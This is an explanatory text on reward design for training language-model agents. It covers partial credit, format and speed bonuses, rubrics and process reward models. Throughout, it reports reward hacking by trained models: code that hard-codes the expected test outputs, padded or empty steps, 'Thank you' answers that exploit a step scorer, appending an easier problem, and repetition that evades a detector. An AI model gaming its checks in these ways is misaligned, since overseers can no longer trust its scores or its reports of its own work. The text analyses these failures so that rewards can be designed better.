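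An arm that keeps holding the brick may be making its best choice. If 100 steps remain, holding the brick earns 25 points. Trying to stack it takes ten steps without reward. Success earns 90 points over the remaining steps, while failure leaves the brick out of reach and earns nothing. Stacking is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time, and an arm early in training succeeds far less often.

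Measuring the height from a different point prevents the flip, but it doesn't stop the arm from holding on. Unlike potential-based shaping, partial credit and milestone bonuses let the agent keep the reward for a stage, so they can change which behaviour is best.

### When partial credit favours a shortcut

Programming tasks can present the same choice between a safe partial reward and a risky full one. Suppose a model earns the share of tests its code passes. It can write code that recognises the inputs of the easy tests and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem, which earns 0.6 for certain. A real attempt passes every test with probability 0.3 and otherwise earns 0.2, so on average it earns

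0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

Partial credit therefore favours the shortcut. A success-only reward favours the real attempt, which earns 0.3 on average, while the shortcut earns 0.

More generally, let the shortcut earn *c*, let a real attempt succeed with probability *p* and earn 1, and let a failed attempt earn *f*. The real attempt earns more on average if *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* > *c*, which means

*p* > (*c* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

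With *c* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, the model has to succeed more than half the time for honest work to earn more reward on average than the shortcut. As the model becomes more capable, *p* usually rises, and so does *f*, because its failed attempts pass more tests. But a more capable model may also find a better shortcut.

| Agent | Shortcut earns | Success rate | Failed attempt earns | Real attempt earns on average | Partial credit favours |
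|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.6 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.19 | Shortcut |
| Intermediate | 0.6 | 30% | 0.2 | 0.44 | Shortcut |
| Advanced | 0.6 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.64 | Real attempt |
| Advanced, with a better shortcut | 0.9 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.85 | Shortcut |

An agent may also never reach the advanced stage, because it gets no practice at the task while it takes the shortcut. Suppose a GRPO group contains four shortcuts and four real attempts, one of which succeeds. The success has an advantage of +1.89, each shortcut +0.38 and each failed attempt −1.13. If something in the text distinguishes the successful attempt from the failed ones, the model can learn it. But if the success was mostly luck, the three failures outweigh it, and real attempts become rarer.

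Adding a bonus *B* for passing every test lowers the required success rate to (*c* − *f*)/(1 + *B* − *f*). In the original example, a bonus of 1 lowers it from 50% to 22%, so a model that succeeds 30% of the time does better by trying. But for any fixed bonus, the shortcut still earns more reward on average when problems are hard enough. If the shortcut passes every test, it also earns the bonus, so no bonus helps. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that per-test credit did little to stop an exploit that earned full marks.

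The formula also implies that partial credit is harmless if a failed attempt earns at least as much as the shortcut, because the agent then loses nothing by trying. Designers can arrange this by rewarding only milestones that every real attempt passes through, and by letting the agent keep the reward if it later fails. The robot arm held on because it had to give up its grasping reward to try stacking.

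### Format rewards on hard problems

Language models often earn a small reward for the form of an answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes rules that check whether an answer follows a required format. Such a rule helps the marking program find the answer, but it also rewards wrong answers that follow the format.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, worked out when the format reward dominates. Let a correct answer earn α, a wrong answer in the right format earn β, and anything else earn γ. Since every correct answer has the right format, this amounts to a reward of α − β for being correct and a separate reward of β − γ for format. The update then pulls the model towards two kinds of reasoning:

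- reasoning that leads to correct answers, with a weight of (α − β) · P(correct)
- reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers, right or wrong, with a weight of (β − γ) · P(format)

Suppose the three rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0. On an easy problem, where half the answers are correct and 90% are well formatted, the weights are 0.45 for correctness and 0.09 for format, so correctness gets five times the weight. On a hard problem, where 1% are correct and 50% are well formatted, the weights are 0.009 and 0.05, so format gets more than five times the weight. If long reasoning often runs out of space before the model can write its answer, the model may learn to stop thinking early and give a guess in the right format.

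This danger shrinks as the model learns the format. Once every answer is well formatted, all of the model's reasoning leads to well-formatted answers, so training it towards such reasoning changes nothing.

Zhou and colleagues point out that only the differences between the three rewards matter, so giving well-formatted wrong answers a negative score does not by itself discourage them. Rewards of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.5 have exactly the same effect as 1, 0.1 and 0.

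They also derive a correction, which divides each of the two rewards by how often the model currently earns it. On the hard problem, a correct answer would then earn 90 points for correctness, and the two weights would return to 0.9 and 0.1. But the correction adds noise. When the success rate is 1%, designers need many attempts to estimate it, and a single lucky answer has a very large effect. If no attempt succeeds, the estimated rate is zero and they can't divide by it.

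GRPO can give a tiny format reward a large effect when nothing else in the group varies, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, but four earn 0.01 for format and the other four earn nothing. The well-formatted answers then have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong.

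### Bonuses for speed

Designers also often reward speed alongside success. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain administrator access to practice computers with known weaknesses. The model earned +1 for success and −1 for failure, with a small penalty for invalid commands. The researchers tested two bonuses, which the model received only if it succeeded. One gave up to 1 point for using fewer rounds, where a round is one call to the model and the commands it issues. The other gave up to 0.1 points for taking less time.

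They trained the agent with each reward for 1,000 steps and tested it on practice computers it hadn't seen in training. The table gives the share of these it solved within 20 rounds.

| Reward | At the selected checkpoint | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
| Success and fewer rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Success and less time | 90% | 87% |
| Success and both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

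The four rewards were nearly equal at their best, but by the end of training the bonus for fewer rounds had lowered success by 8 points, both with and without the bonus for time. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so one 8-point difference could be due to chance, but finding it in both comparisons makes that less likely.

Success on the training computers stayed high with all four rewards, so designers watching only the training results would have missed the drop. Normann and colleagues suspect that the bonus taught the agent to try familiar approaches before looking for evidence that they would work. This saved rounds on the training computers but failed more often on new ones.

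A large speed bonus can also lower the success rate during training itself. Suppose a careful agent takes ten rounds and succeeds 95% of the time, while a hasty one takes two rounds and succeeds 85% of the time. With a bonus of 1 minus the share of the 20 rounds used, the hasty agent earns more on average (1.47 versus 1.38) even though it fails three times as often.

The size of the bonus limits this trade. If success earns *V* more reward than failure and the bonus is at most *B*, the policy with the highest expected reward succeeds at least *V*/(*V* + *B*) times as often as the most reliable policy. With *V* = 2, a bonus of up to 1 can reduce successes by up to a third, and a bonus of up to 0.1 can reduce them by up to about 5%. Normann and colleagues also left out the division by the standard deviation, so the smaller bonus stayed small in groups where every attempt succeeded.

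### Rewards written by language models

Some designers ask a language model to write the reward function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward programs for small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They found two common faults. In the first, which they call reward flooding, the agent accumulates the added rewards without completing the task. In the second, the language model misinterpreted the environment's data, so its program rewarded the wrong thing.

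On LavaGap, a task where the agent has to get past lava, agents with no added reward succeeded 64.4% of the time. With a reward program that the model wrote in a single attempt, they succeeded 38.2% of the time, though results varied widely between runs. On a small version of the key-and-door task, success fell from 99.8% to 85.3%. The original reward already worked on both tasks, so adding to it could help only a little and could still do harm.

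A larger version of the key-and-door task gave the opposite result. Agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without added rewards, compared with 97.6% when the language model could revise its program after short trial runs. But the model also received warnings about common faults when it revised, and these warnings seem to account for much of the improvement. When the researchers gave the same warnings before the first attempt, revising showed no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons, after correction for multiple testing.

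The generated programs also varied unpredictably in quality. On the larger key-and-door task, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 points across programs, but only 0.3 points across training runs with the same program. A designer who generates one program and trains with it several times could therefore get consistent results that mostly reflect which program happened to be generated.

### Rubrics and what they leave out

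For many questions, no rule can check the answer. Designers may then write a rubric, a weighted checklist of what a good answer should do, and have another language model decide which criteria the answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the formula

R = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *s*ₖ is 1 if the grading model judges that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

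An agent can exploit this form of partial credit by learning what the grader wrongly accepts, or by meeting the listed criteria while getting worse at everything else. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader, then checked the results with three stronger models from different companies.

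To measure the grader's errors, the researchers took the criteria it had newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier, and calculated the share that all three checking models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, but the strong grader made them about a seventh as often. When a criterion required two things, they often accepted an answer with only one. They also gave credit for claims that the answer never stated, or for being on the right topic without making the required point.

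A better grader didn't fix the rubric, however. After a model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

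One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and only 8.6% to accuracy or to things it should avoid. A rubric might give one point for each of nine useful facts and one point for avoiding errors. A short, accurate answer with five of the facts would then earn 6 points, while a long answer with eight of the facts and several errors would earn 8. It is much easier for a rubric's writer to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead.

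Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved this cause. They found that answers meeting more of the inclusion criteria also tended to be longer and make more claims, but they didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria. They also used language models as judges throughout and trained only once in each setting. They suggest adding criteria for specific faults, reweighting the rubric or updating it during training. Each of these takes more work, and the rubric still won't penalize faults that nobody has thought of.

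### Repairing the reward for a web form

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on training language models, combines several remedies in the example of an agent that fills in web forms. The agent has to open a page, fill in the fields, reach a review page and submit the form. If it earns a reward whenever it fills in a field, it may keep filling in fields and never submit. Verma offers the example as advice and reports no measurements, but simple numbers can illustrate what each remedy does.

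Suppose the form has five fields, each action that fills one earns 0.1, and submitting the form correctly earns 1. An agent can earn 5 in 50 steps by filling in the same field over and over. If each field earns its reward only once, the fields add at most 0.5 in total, and the agent gains nothing by refilling one.

Giving each bonus only once also limits how much harm the bonuses can do. If an agent can collect at most *M* in bonuses per episode, the best policy under the combined reward gives up at most *M* of the expected task reward, because the bonuses can't make up for a larger loss. Wang and colleagues point out that it may still give up some. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1, picking up a key earns a one-time bonus of 0.2, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A ten-step detour to the key reduces the value of the goal by at most 0.1, so the agent gets more combined reward by fetching the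 key, even if the door is already open. The designer must also record which bonuses the agent has received, and the agent needs access to that record to predict its rewards.

An agent rewarded for typing into a form field might type anything. Verma therefore recommends checking the state the agent has reached instead of the action it took, so the agent earns the reward for a field only when the field contains the correct value. If the agent tries to submit the form and fails, it keeps its reward for the correct fields, so it has no reason to stop before submitting.

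Rewarding milestones requires a reliable check for each one, which many tasks lack. Normann and colleagues gave their security agent no reward for intermediate progress because they had no dependable way to verify it. Designers can train a model to score the steps, but the agent may learn to exploit that model. Checking the state doesn't help if the check measures the wrong thing. The arm rewarded for the height of the Lego brick, for example, exploited that measure by flipping the brick.

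Speed and tidiness matter only if the agent submits the form, so designers can make those rewards conditional on success. Verma tested this on another agent, which answered questions by searching for documents. When Verma simply added all the rewards together, the agent learned to support its answers with documents, cut its costs and repeat fewer searches, but it gave fewer exactly correct answers, even though the total reward looked good throughout. Verma got better results by multiplying the additional rewards by a gate, a number that depends on how closely the answer's words match those of the correct answer. The gate was 0 for no match, 0.31 for a half match and 0.73 for a perfect one.

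Verma also tried scaling every reward to vary by the same amount, which worked less well because correctness then counted no more than avoiding repeated searches.

A gate shouldn't apply to every reward. If it multiplies a penalty for unsafe or repeated actions, an agent that fails the task escapes the penalty. For the web-form agent, Verma keeps such penalties outside the gate:

R = R(success) + R(format) + R(safety) − R(loops) + *g* · [R(speed) + R(path quality)]

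Here *g* is the gate. A strict gate is 1 if the agent submits the form correctly and 0 otherwise.

Early in training, the agent rarely succeeds, so a strict gate keeps the gated rewards at zero almost all the time. If all the incremental rewards are gated, the agent can learn only from success. Verma therefore recommends starting with a softer gate that also opens partly for verified progress. For example, *g* could be 0.3 when all the fields are correct but the agent hasn't submitted the form, and designers could lower this to 0 once the agent succeeds regularly.

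While the gate is soft, an agent can again earn some reward for speed without finishing, so designers have to decide when to tighten it. Tightening it too early removes the feedback, but waiting too long may let the agent learn to stop short. The right time may also depend on the agent, since Wu and colleagues' switch from partial credit to a success-only reward suited their smaller models but not their largest.

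## Scoring the steps of a long task

Designers can't write a simple rule to check whether a line of a proof is sound, or whether an agent editing a film was right to look at a shot again. For such tasks, they can use a process reward model (PRM), which gives each step a score called a process reward.

DeepSeek abandoned this approach for R1, partly because it expected the policy to exploit the scoring model. Experiments elsewhere suggest that this worry was justified, but they also show that the results depend heavily on how designers turn the separate scores into a reward and how long they keep using them.

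### What the scoring model learns from

Labels for whole solutions are fairly easy to get. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to train an outcome reward model. A language model writes many solutions, a program marks each as right or wrong by its final answer, and the reward model learns to predict the mark from the text. A PRM needs a label for every step, and a correct final answer doesn't show which steps were sound.

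People can write these labels. The best-known collection, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labelled steps but covers only about 12,000 mathematical problems. Singh, Chen and colleagues instead scored each step by having a model complete the solution from there several times. This costs less than human labelling, but it still takes a lot of computation and requires a known answer.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, scored steps without human labels or correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority decided whether each step was correct. The majority verdict matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the checking model the correct answer produced slightly worse training data than the majority vote. Rahman and colleagues explain that the model then tended to accept flawed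 steps that led to a correct answer, and to reject sound steps in a solution that ended wrongly.

### How a step score changes the update

GRPO with an outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent works well for forty turns and ruins the result in the last five, training makes all forty-five turns less likely. These errors tend to average out, because useful turns appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but this can take many attempts when each one is long and groups are small.

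Step scores can separate the good turns from the bad ones within a single attempt. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, add them to the advantage:

*A*(*i*,*t*) = *A*(*i*) + λ · (*r*(*i*,*t*) − μ(*t*)) / σ(*t*)

Here *A*(*i*) is the ordinary GRPO advantage of attempt *i*, and *r*(*i*,*t*) is the score of its turn *t*. The mean μ(*t*) and standard deviation σ(*t*) come from the scores for turn *t* in all attempts at the same task. The weight λ sets how much the turn scores count.

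In the earlier group of eight answers, two right and six wrong, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. If λ is 0.5, a turn in a failed attempt that scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean gets an advantage of −0.58 + 0.75 = +0.17, so the update makes that turn slightly more likely. A turn in a successful attempt that scored 2 standard deviations below the mean drops from +1.73 to +0.73, so the update still reinforces this bad turn, but less. The update would discourage the turn only if its score were at least about 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, which is impossible in a group of eight.

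If all eight attempts fail, *A*(*i*) is zero for each and only the step term remains. The agent can still learn from a task it has never completed, as it can with other forms of partial credit, but the direction of the update then depends entirely on the scoring model.

This formula credits each turn only with its own score. Other methods add the step scores to the reward and also credit each step with everything that comes after it. The agent's best plan then depends on how the scores are combined.

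### One set of scores, three rankings

Consider three attempts at the same problem. Attempt A begins well but ends with a serious mistake, attempt B is padded with steps that contribute little, and attempt C is short and sound.

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Change from a starting estimate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (late mistake) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| B (padded) | 0.5 six times | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
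| C (sound) | 0.9 three times | 2.7 | 0.9 | +0.4 |

Summing the scores ranks the padded attempt first. Each extra padding step would add another 0.5, so the agent could keep raising its reward until it ran out of space. The same happens with any scoring model that usually gives harmless steps positive scores, even if useful steps score higher.

Taking the minimum gives an attempt the score of its worst step. Extra steps can't raise that score, so attempt B gains nothing by being long.

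In the last column, each score is treated as an estimate of the chance that the attempt will still succeed, and the reward for each step is the change in this estimate. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the total is the last score minus the starting estimate. Here, though, the last score isn't set to 0. The total can therefore be higher for good attempts, but the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

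Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewarding Progress* for measuring a step's progress by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. If the estimate is how often the model itself succeeds from each point, rewarding these changes should on average give the same updates as rewarding the outcome. They therefore base the estimate on how often a different model would succeed.

The minimum and the change give different results when an agent corrects itself. If an attempt scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 because the agent makes a mistake and then fixes it, the minimum is 0.2 but the change is +0.4. On long tasks, where much of the skill is noticing and fixing mistakes, using the minimum could discourage attempts that deserve a high reward.

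None of these forms can correct a wrong score. Suppose the scoring model gives 0.95 to a polite sentence unrelated to the problem. An attempt consisting only of this sentence has a minimum of 0.95 and a change of +0.45, and beats attempt C on both.

### Padding in practice

Gao and colleagues tested step scores by using PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They rewarded the model for correct answers and added scores from either an outcome reward model or a process reward model. Neither addition improved on the reward for correct answers alone. The outcome reward model made little difference, probably because it could only estimate whether an answer was correct, which the training program already checked exactly.

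The PRM made the results worse. The model's solutions grew longer and had more steps, many of them very short, and eventually some were a single word or an emoji. In a solution to a problem about the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were meaningless and scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they still added to the total. The solution had a return of 146.42, whereas a correct answer alone was worth 1.

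Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. One, called Clip, replaces each step score *r* with

min(*r* − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses points. With η = 0.7, attempts A, B and C above would get −0.6, −1.2 and 0. The padded attempt is now the worst, because each mediocre step costs 0.2. With η = 0.5, however, attempt B would get 0, the same as C, and the reward for the correct answer would have to separate them. Clip could also favour attempts with very few steps, since each step can only lose points.

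The other remedy, Delta, uses the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps as rewards and drops the reward for the last step, where the check of the final answer supplies the reward instead. Because the differences cancel when added up, repeating a step can't keep adding reward. Gao and colleagues tested both methods on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that they consistently made training more stable. They kept the reward for correct answers in every test, so the results don't show that bounded step scores are enough by themselves.

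### Rewarding the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation* that people commonly use PRMs to score a solution by its worst step when choosing the best of many finished solutions, but add up the step scores during reinforcement learning. The paper's method, PURE, uses the lowest step score for training as well.

Let *r*₁ to *r*ₙ be the scores of a solution's *n* steps, and let step *w* have the lowest score. PURE gives every step up to and including *w* a return of *r*_w, because the earlier steps led up to the worst one. It gives every later step a return of 0, because those steps can't change the minimum.

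To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers multiply each score by a weight before adding them up as usual:

*r*ᵢ\* = *r*ᵢ · exp(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(−*r*ⱼ/*T*)

Lower scores get larger weights, and the setting *T* controls how much larger. As *T* approaches 0, all the weight goes to the worst step. Cheng and colleagues used *T* = 0.1. For attempt A, this gives the score of 0.1 a weight of 0.998, and the three weighted scores add up to 0.10. The totals for B and C are 0.5 and 0.9. The weights always add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average and can't exceed the highest step score, however many steps there are.

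They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K, then used it to train three language models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. They compared three rewards. One checked the final answer to every problem, another used only the step scores, and the third used step scores on every problem and also checked the final answers to a random 10% of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks for the best saved version of each model.

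| Model | Before training | All answers checked | Step scores only | Step scores, 10% of answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

When the researchers summed the step scores instead of taking the minimum, training collapsed at training step 25, with or without the checked answers. By training step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, below the 39.5% that the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had before training. When the researchers used the minimum, models trained on step scores matched the accuracy of models trained on checked answers on the MATH-500 benchmark in about 30% as many training steps.

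That saving is measured in updates and leaves out computing and labour. Each update also requires running the PRM, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of human labels. The extra computing is probably modest, though, because the PRM reads each solution once and doesn't have to complete it several times.

The largest figure in the table, 53.3%, also depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. The model trained with both kinds of reward scored 82.5% on it, compared with 60% for the model trained with all answers checked. On the other four benchmarks, their averages were 46.0% and 45.3%. For the other two language models, the combined reward was about 3.5 points ahead even without AMC23, so the advantage doesn't depend on that benchmark alone.

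Changing to the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it when step scores were the only reward. In one run, accuracy fell sharply at about training step 270 while the step scores kept rising, and something similar happened in every other run that used only step scores. The good results for step scores alone therefore come from models saved before the collapse. Designers still need some problems with known answers to tell when to stop training. Including known answers for 10% of the problems in the reward kept training stable in the main experiments.

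### How the agent exploited the minimum and the sum

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of exploit. In the runs that summed the scores, the model learned to think about the problem without solving it. Their example is a solution with three steps of planning, which scored well, followed by six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. Summing the scores made the planning much more likely and the wrong calculations less likely, so the model could most easily raise its total score by planning and then stopping.

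In other runs, the model wrote its whole answer as one extremely long step. This happened because the researchers calculated the advantage by subtracting an average score, the baseline, for every step, so answers with more steps lost more. If an answer's weighted scores total 0.9 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, the answer ends up at −0.1 with ten steps and +0.8 with one. Cheng and colleagues removed this exploit by calculating the baseline per token.

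The exploit that ended the runs without checked answers was simpler. The model wrote "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues' PRM scores a step from the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows. A polite opening contains no mistake, so it scores high, and with no later steps that score is also the minimum for the whole answer. Checking some final answers removes the advantage of doing this. They suggest that a PRM that writes out its judgement might also catch the exploit, but they didn't test one.

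In one run, the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores, and training failed even though a program checked the answers. At training step 361, some solutions that the program had marked correct began to repeat themselves at great length. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed. The researchers tried giving no reward for correct answers in repetitive solutions, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition detector missed. The PRM missed the repetition too, probably because its training data contained nothing like it.

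### The agent controls the number of steps

Rahman and colleagues trained process reward models that write out their judgements. Their best one explains its verdict on each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found that the model's exploits changed depending on how the reward was calculated.

In one version, the reward was

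0.4 · (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 · (final verdict)

The agent can raise the share of correct steps without fixing any errors. If one step in five is wrong, the share is 80%. If the agent splits the correct steps into smaller ones, so that one step in twenty is wrong, the share rises to 95%. The model learned to do roughly this. After 80 training steps, it solved one problem in 19 steps. After 270, it used 39 steps for the same problem, splitting simple additions into several intermediate calculations. This version gave the worst results of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

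Another version, adapted from earlier work, divided each step's score by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a correct solution written as a single step earned 1, so the model learned to put everything into one step.

These exploits are opposites, but both arise because the agent writes the solution and so controls where each step ends. A reward that depends on the number of steps encourages the agent to change that number, whether or not the reasoning improves. A tool-using agent also controls the number of steps when each tool call counts as one.

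Rahman and colleagues found a third exploit. When they did not restrict the form of a solution, the model attempted the given problem and then added a different problem that it could solve. The PRM gave full marks based on the added problem. With both kinds of PRM they tested, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. They stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

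In their simplest reward, the PRM checked every step in writing, but the agent's reward depended only on the final verdict. Training with this reward and the restriction on form raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, while training on known answers raised it from the same level to 43.9%. A PRM that explained its judgements also gave better results than one that only labelled the steps.

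A PRM makes mistakes, but it can reject a lucky answer with bad reasoning, which a check of the answer rewards in full. This may be one reason why training with a PRM can work better than training with the right answers. The comparison was also uneven, because the PRM had 14 billion parameters and learned from the judgements of a model with 32 billion, so the smaller model it trained may have benefited from the abilities of both.

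Rahman and colleagues got still better results with a method they call selective advantage, which scored 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict. The method reinforces only the correct steps of solutions that did well and discourages only the incorrect steps of solutions that did badly. All other steps get an advantage of zero. Without a penalty for extra steps, this method also led to longer and longer solutions. The PRM missed most of the errors in them, so the method had little basis for choosing which steps to reinforce or discourage.

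### Learning step scores from whole attempts

The PRMs described so far stayed fixed while the agent changed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, instead keep training theirs on the agent's latest attempts. Their method, iStar, needs no labels for individual steps. After each batch, it pairs better attempts with worse ones and trains a second language model to make the actions of the better attempts more probable. The score of an action is

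*r* = β · log(probability under the second model / probability under the agent's previous policy)

where β sets the scale. If the second model gives an action a probability of 0.3 and the previous policy gave it 0.2, the score is about +0.41β. If the second model gives it 0.1, the score is −0.69β. An action thus scores well if it's typical of attempts that turned out better. As in Zhao and colleagues' formula, a weighted step advantage is then added to the advantage for the outcome.

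On WebShop, the simulated shopping site, success rose from 77.4% with outcome rewards alone to 86.5% when Liu and colleagues added these step scores. On a visual puzzle where the agent pushes boxes onto targets, it rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. These are averages over three runs, though the researchers used the best validation score from each. The agents also finished in fewer steps, rather than padding the tasks with extra ones.

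Retraining may explain part of this. If the agent finds actions that score well but spoil the result, attempts containing them will rank lower in the next pairs, and the actions' scores should fall. A fixed PRM would keep rewarding them. But if every attempt fails in the same way, the method has no pairs to learn from, so it can't replace partial credit on a task the agent never completes. Its scores also can't be better than the ranking of attempts. On a third task, social conversation, Liu and colleagues relied on a language model's judgement of whether the agent had reached its goal.

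### Fading out the step reward

Zhao and colleagues tried a different remedy, using step scores early in training and then removing them. In their October 2026 study, they trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to edit film trailers. They built the tasks from real films and their published trailers, with 716 training tasks from 43 films and 81 test tasks from 6 others.

The agent had four types of task. In content selection, it chose shots for a stretch of the trailer. In narrative sequencing, it put shots in order, and in the rough cut, it decided where each shot should begin and end. In the fine cut, it chose dialogue, music and transitions and produced the finished video. The fine cut was the longest task. After training with an outcome reward alone, the agent took more than 60 turns on it, compared with 30 to 40 on the others.

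The outcome score ranged from 0 to 1 and came from a comparison with the published trailer, judgements by Gemini 3.1 Pro, or both, depending on the task. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn three times. The researchers averaged these scores and added them to the advantage using the formula given earlier, with λ either fixed at 0.5 for all 50 updates or reduced to zero between updates 20 and 30.

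| | Before training | Outcome reward only | Fixed step reward | Step reward faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Attempts cut off | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
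| Tool calls per attempt | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |

With the fixed step reward, the agent looked at more footage, reasoned longer and corrected itself more often. These are sensible habits, and the step scores kept rising, but the outcome score fell after update 30. By the end, 44.1% of attempts ran out of budget before finishing, often while the agent was still gathering evidence. The agent scored 0.482 on content selection, only slightly above the 0.478 it would have scored by choosing every shot.

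The padding exploit can't explain this, because the formula doesn't add up step scores. It compares each turn only with the same-numbered turn in other attempts, so an attempt gains nothing just by having more turns. More likely, the judge usually rated another look at the footage above a decision to finish. An agent that takes the better-rated action on every turn may then never deliver anything. Bounding the total, as PURE does, wouldn't help if each turn is scored on its own and finishing scores lower.

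Removing the step reward takes away the incentive for such behaviour. From update 30 on, the agent could get a positive advantage only by producing a better result than other attempts at the same task. It kept much of what it had learned, and still looked at about 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the agent trained on outcomes alone. It finished far more often than with the fixed step reward, but some of the problem remained, since it still made almost twice as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone and ran out of budget twenty times as often.

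Fading out the step rewards works only if the outcome reward can guide learning on its own, which requires groups whose attempts get different outcome scores. Graded scores, like those for video editing, make such differences likely. With a success-only reward, designers could wait to start fading until a reasonable share of groups contains both successes and failures.

Denser feedback didn't help by itself. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to imitate, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy could see the reference answers, the trained model's overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's. When the copy received suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044.

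### Why the longest task gained most

On the fine cut, the faded step reward scored 45.4% higher than the outcome reward alone. Of the other three tasks, it scored 10.4% higher on one and slightly lower on two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long attempts mix more good and bad turns, which a single advantage can't separate.

To test this, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash label every turn of the untrained model's attempts as positive, neutral or negative. They measured mixing as

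2 · min(*n*₊, *n*₋) / (*n*₊ + *n*₋)

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative turns. The result is 0 if all the non-neutral turns are of one kind, and 1 if the two kinds are equally common. An attempt with 30 positive turns and 10 negative ones has a value of 0.5. The average was 0.65 for the fine cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other tasks.

This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the fine cut differed from the other tasks in more than length. It had the lowest score before training, so it had the most room to improve. It was also the only task scored entirely by a language model. The model that scored the turns and the one that judged the result are both from Google's Gemini family. If both tend to give high scores to the same editing choices, an agent trained on one model's scores could score better with the other without making a better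 trailer. The mixing measure also relied on turn labels from the same model that supplied the step reward. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to compare longer and shorter versions of the same task with the same scoring.

The study also used only one language model, and its 81 test tasks included just 26 fine cuts. Zhao and colleagues ran each test task four times, which reduces the noise in the agent's attempts but doesn't show how much a second training run would have differed. A stronger model might respond differently to fading, as Wu and colleagues' largest model did to a similar switch.

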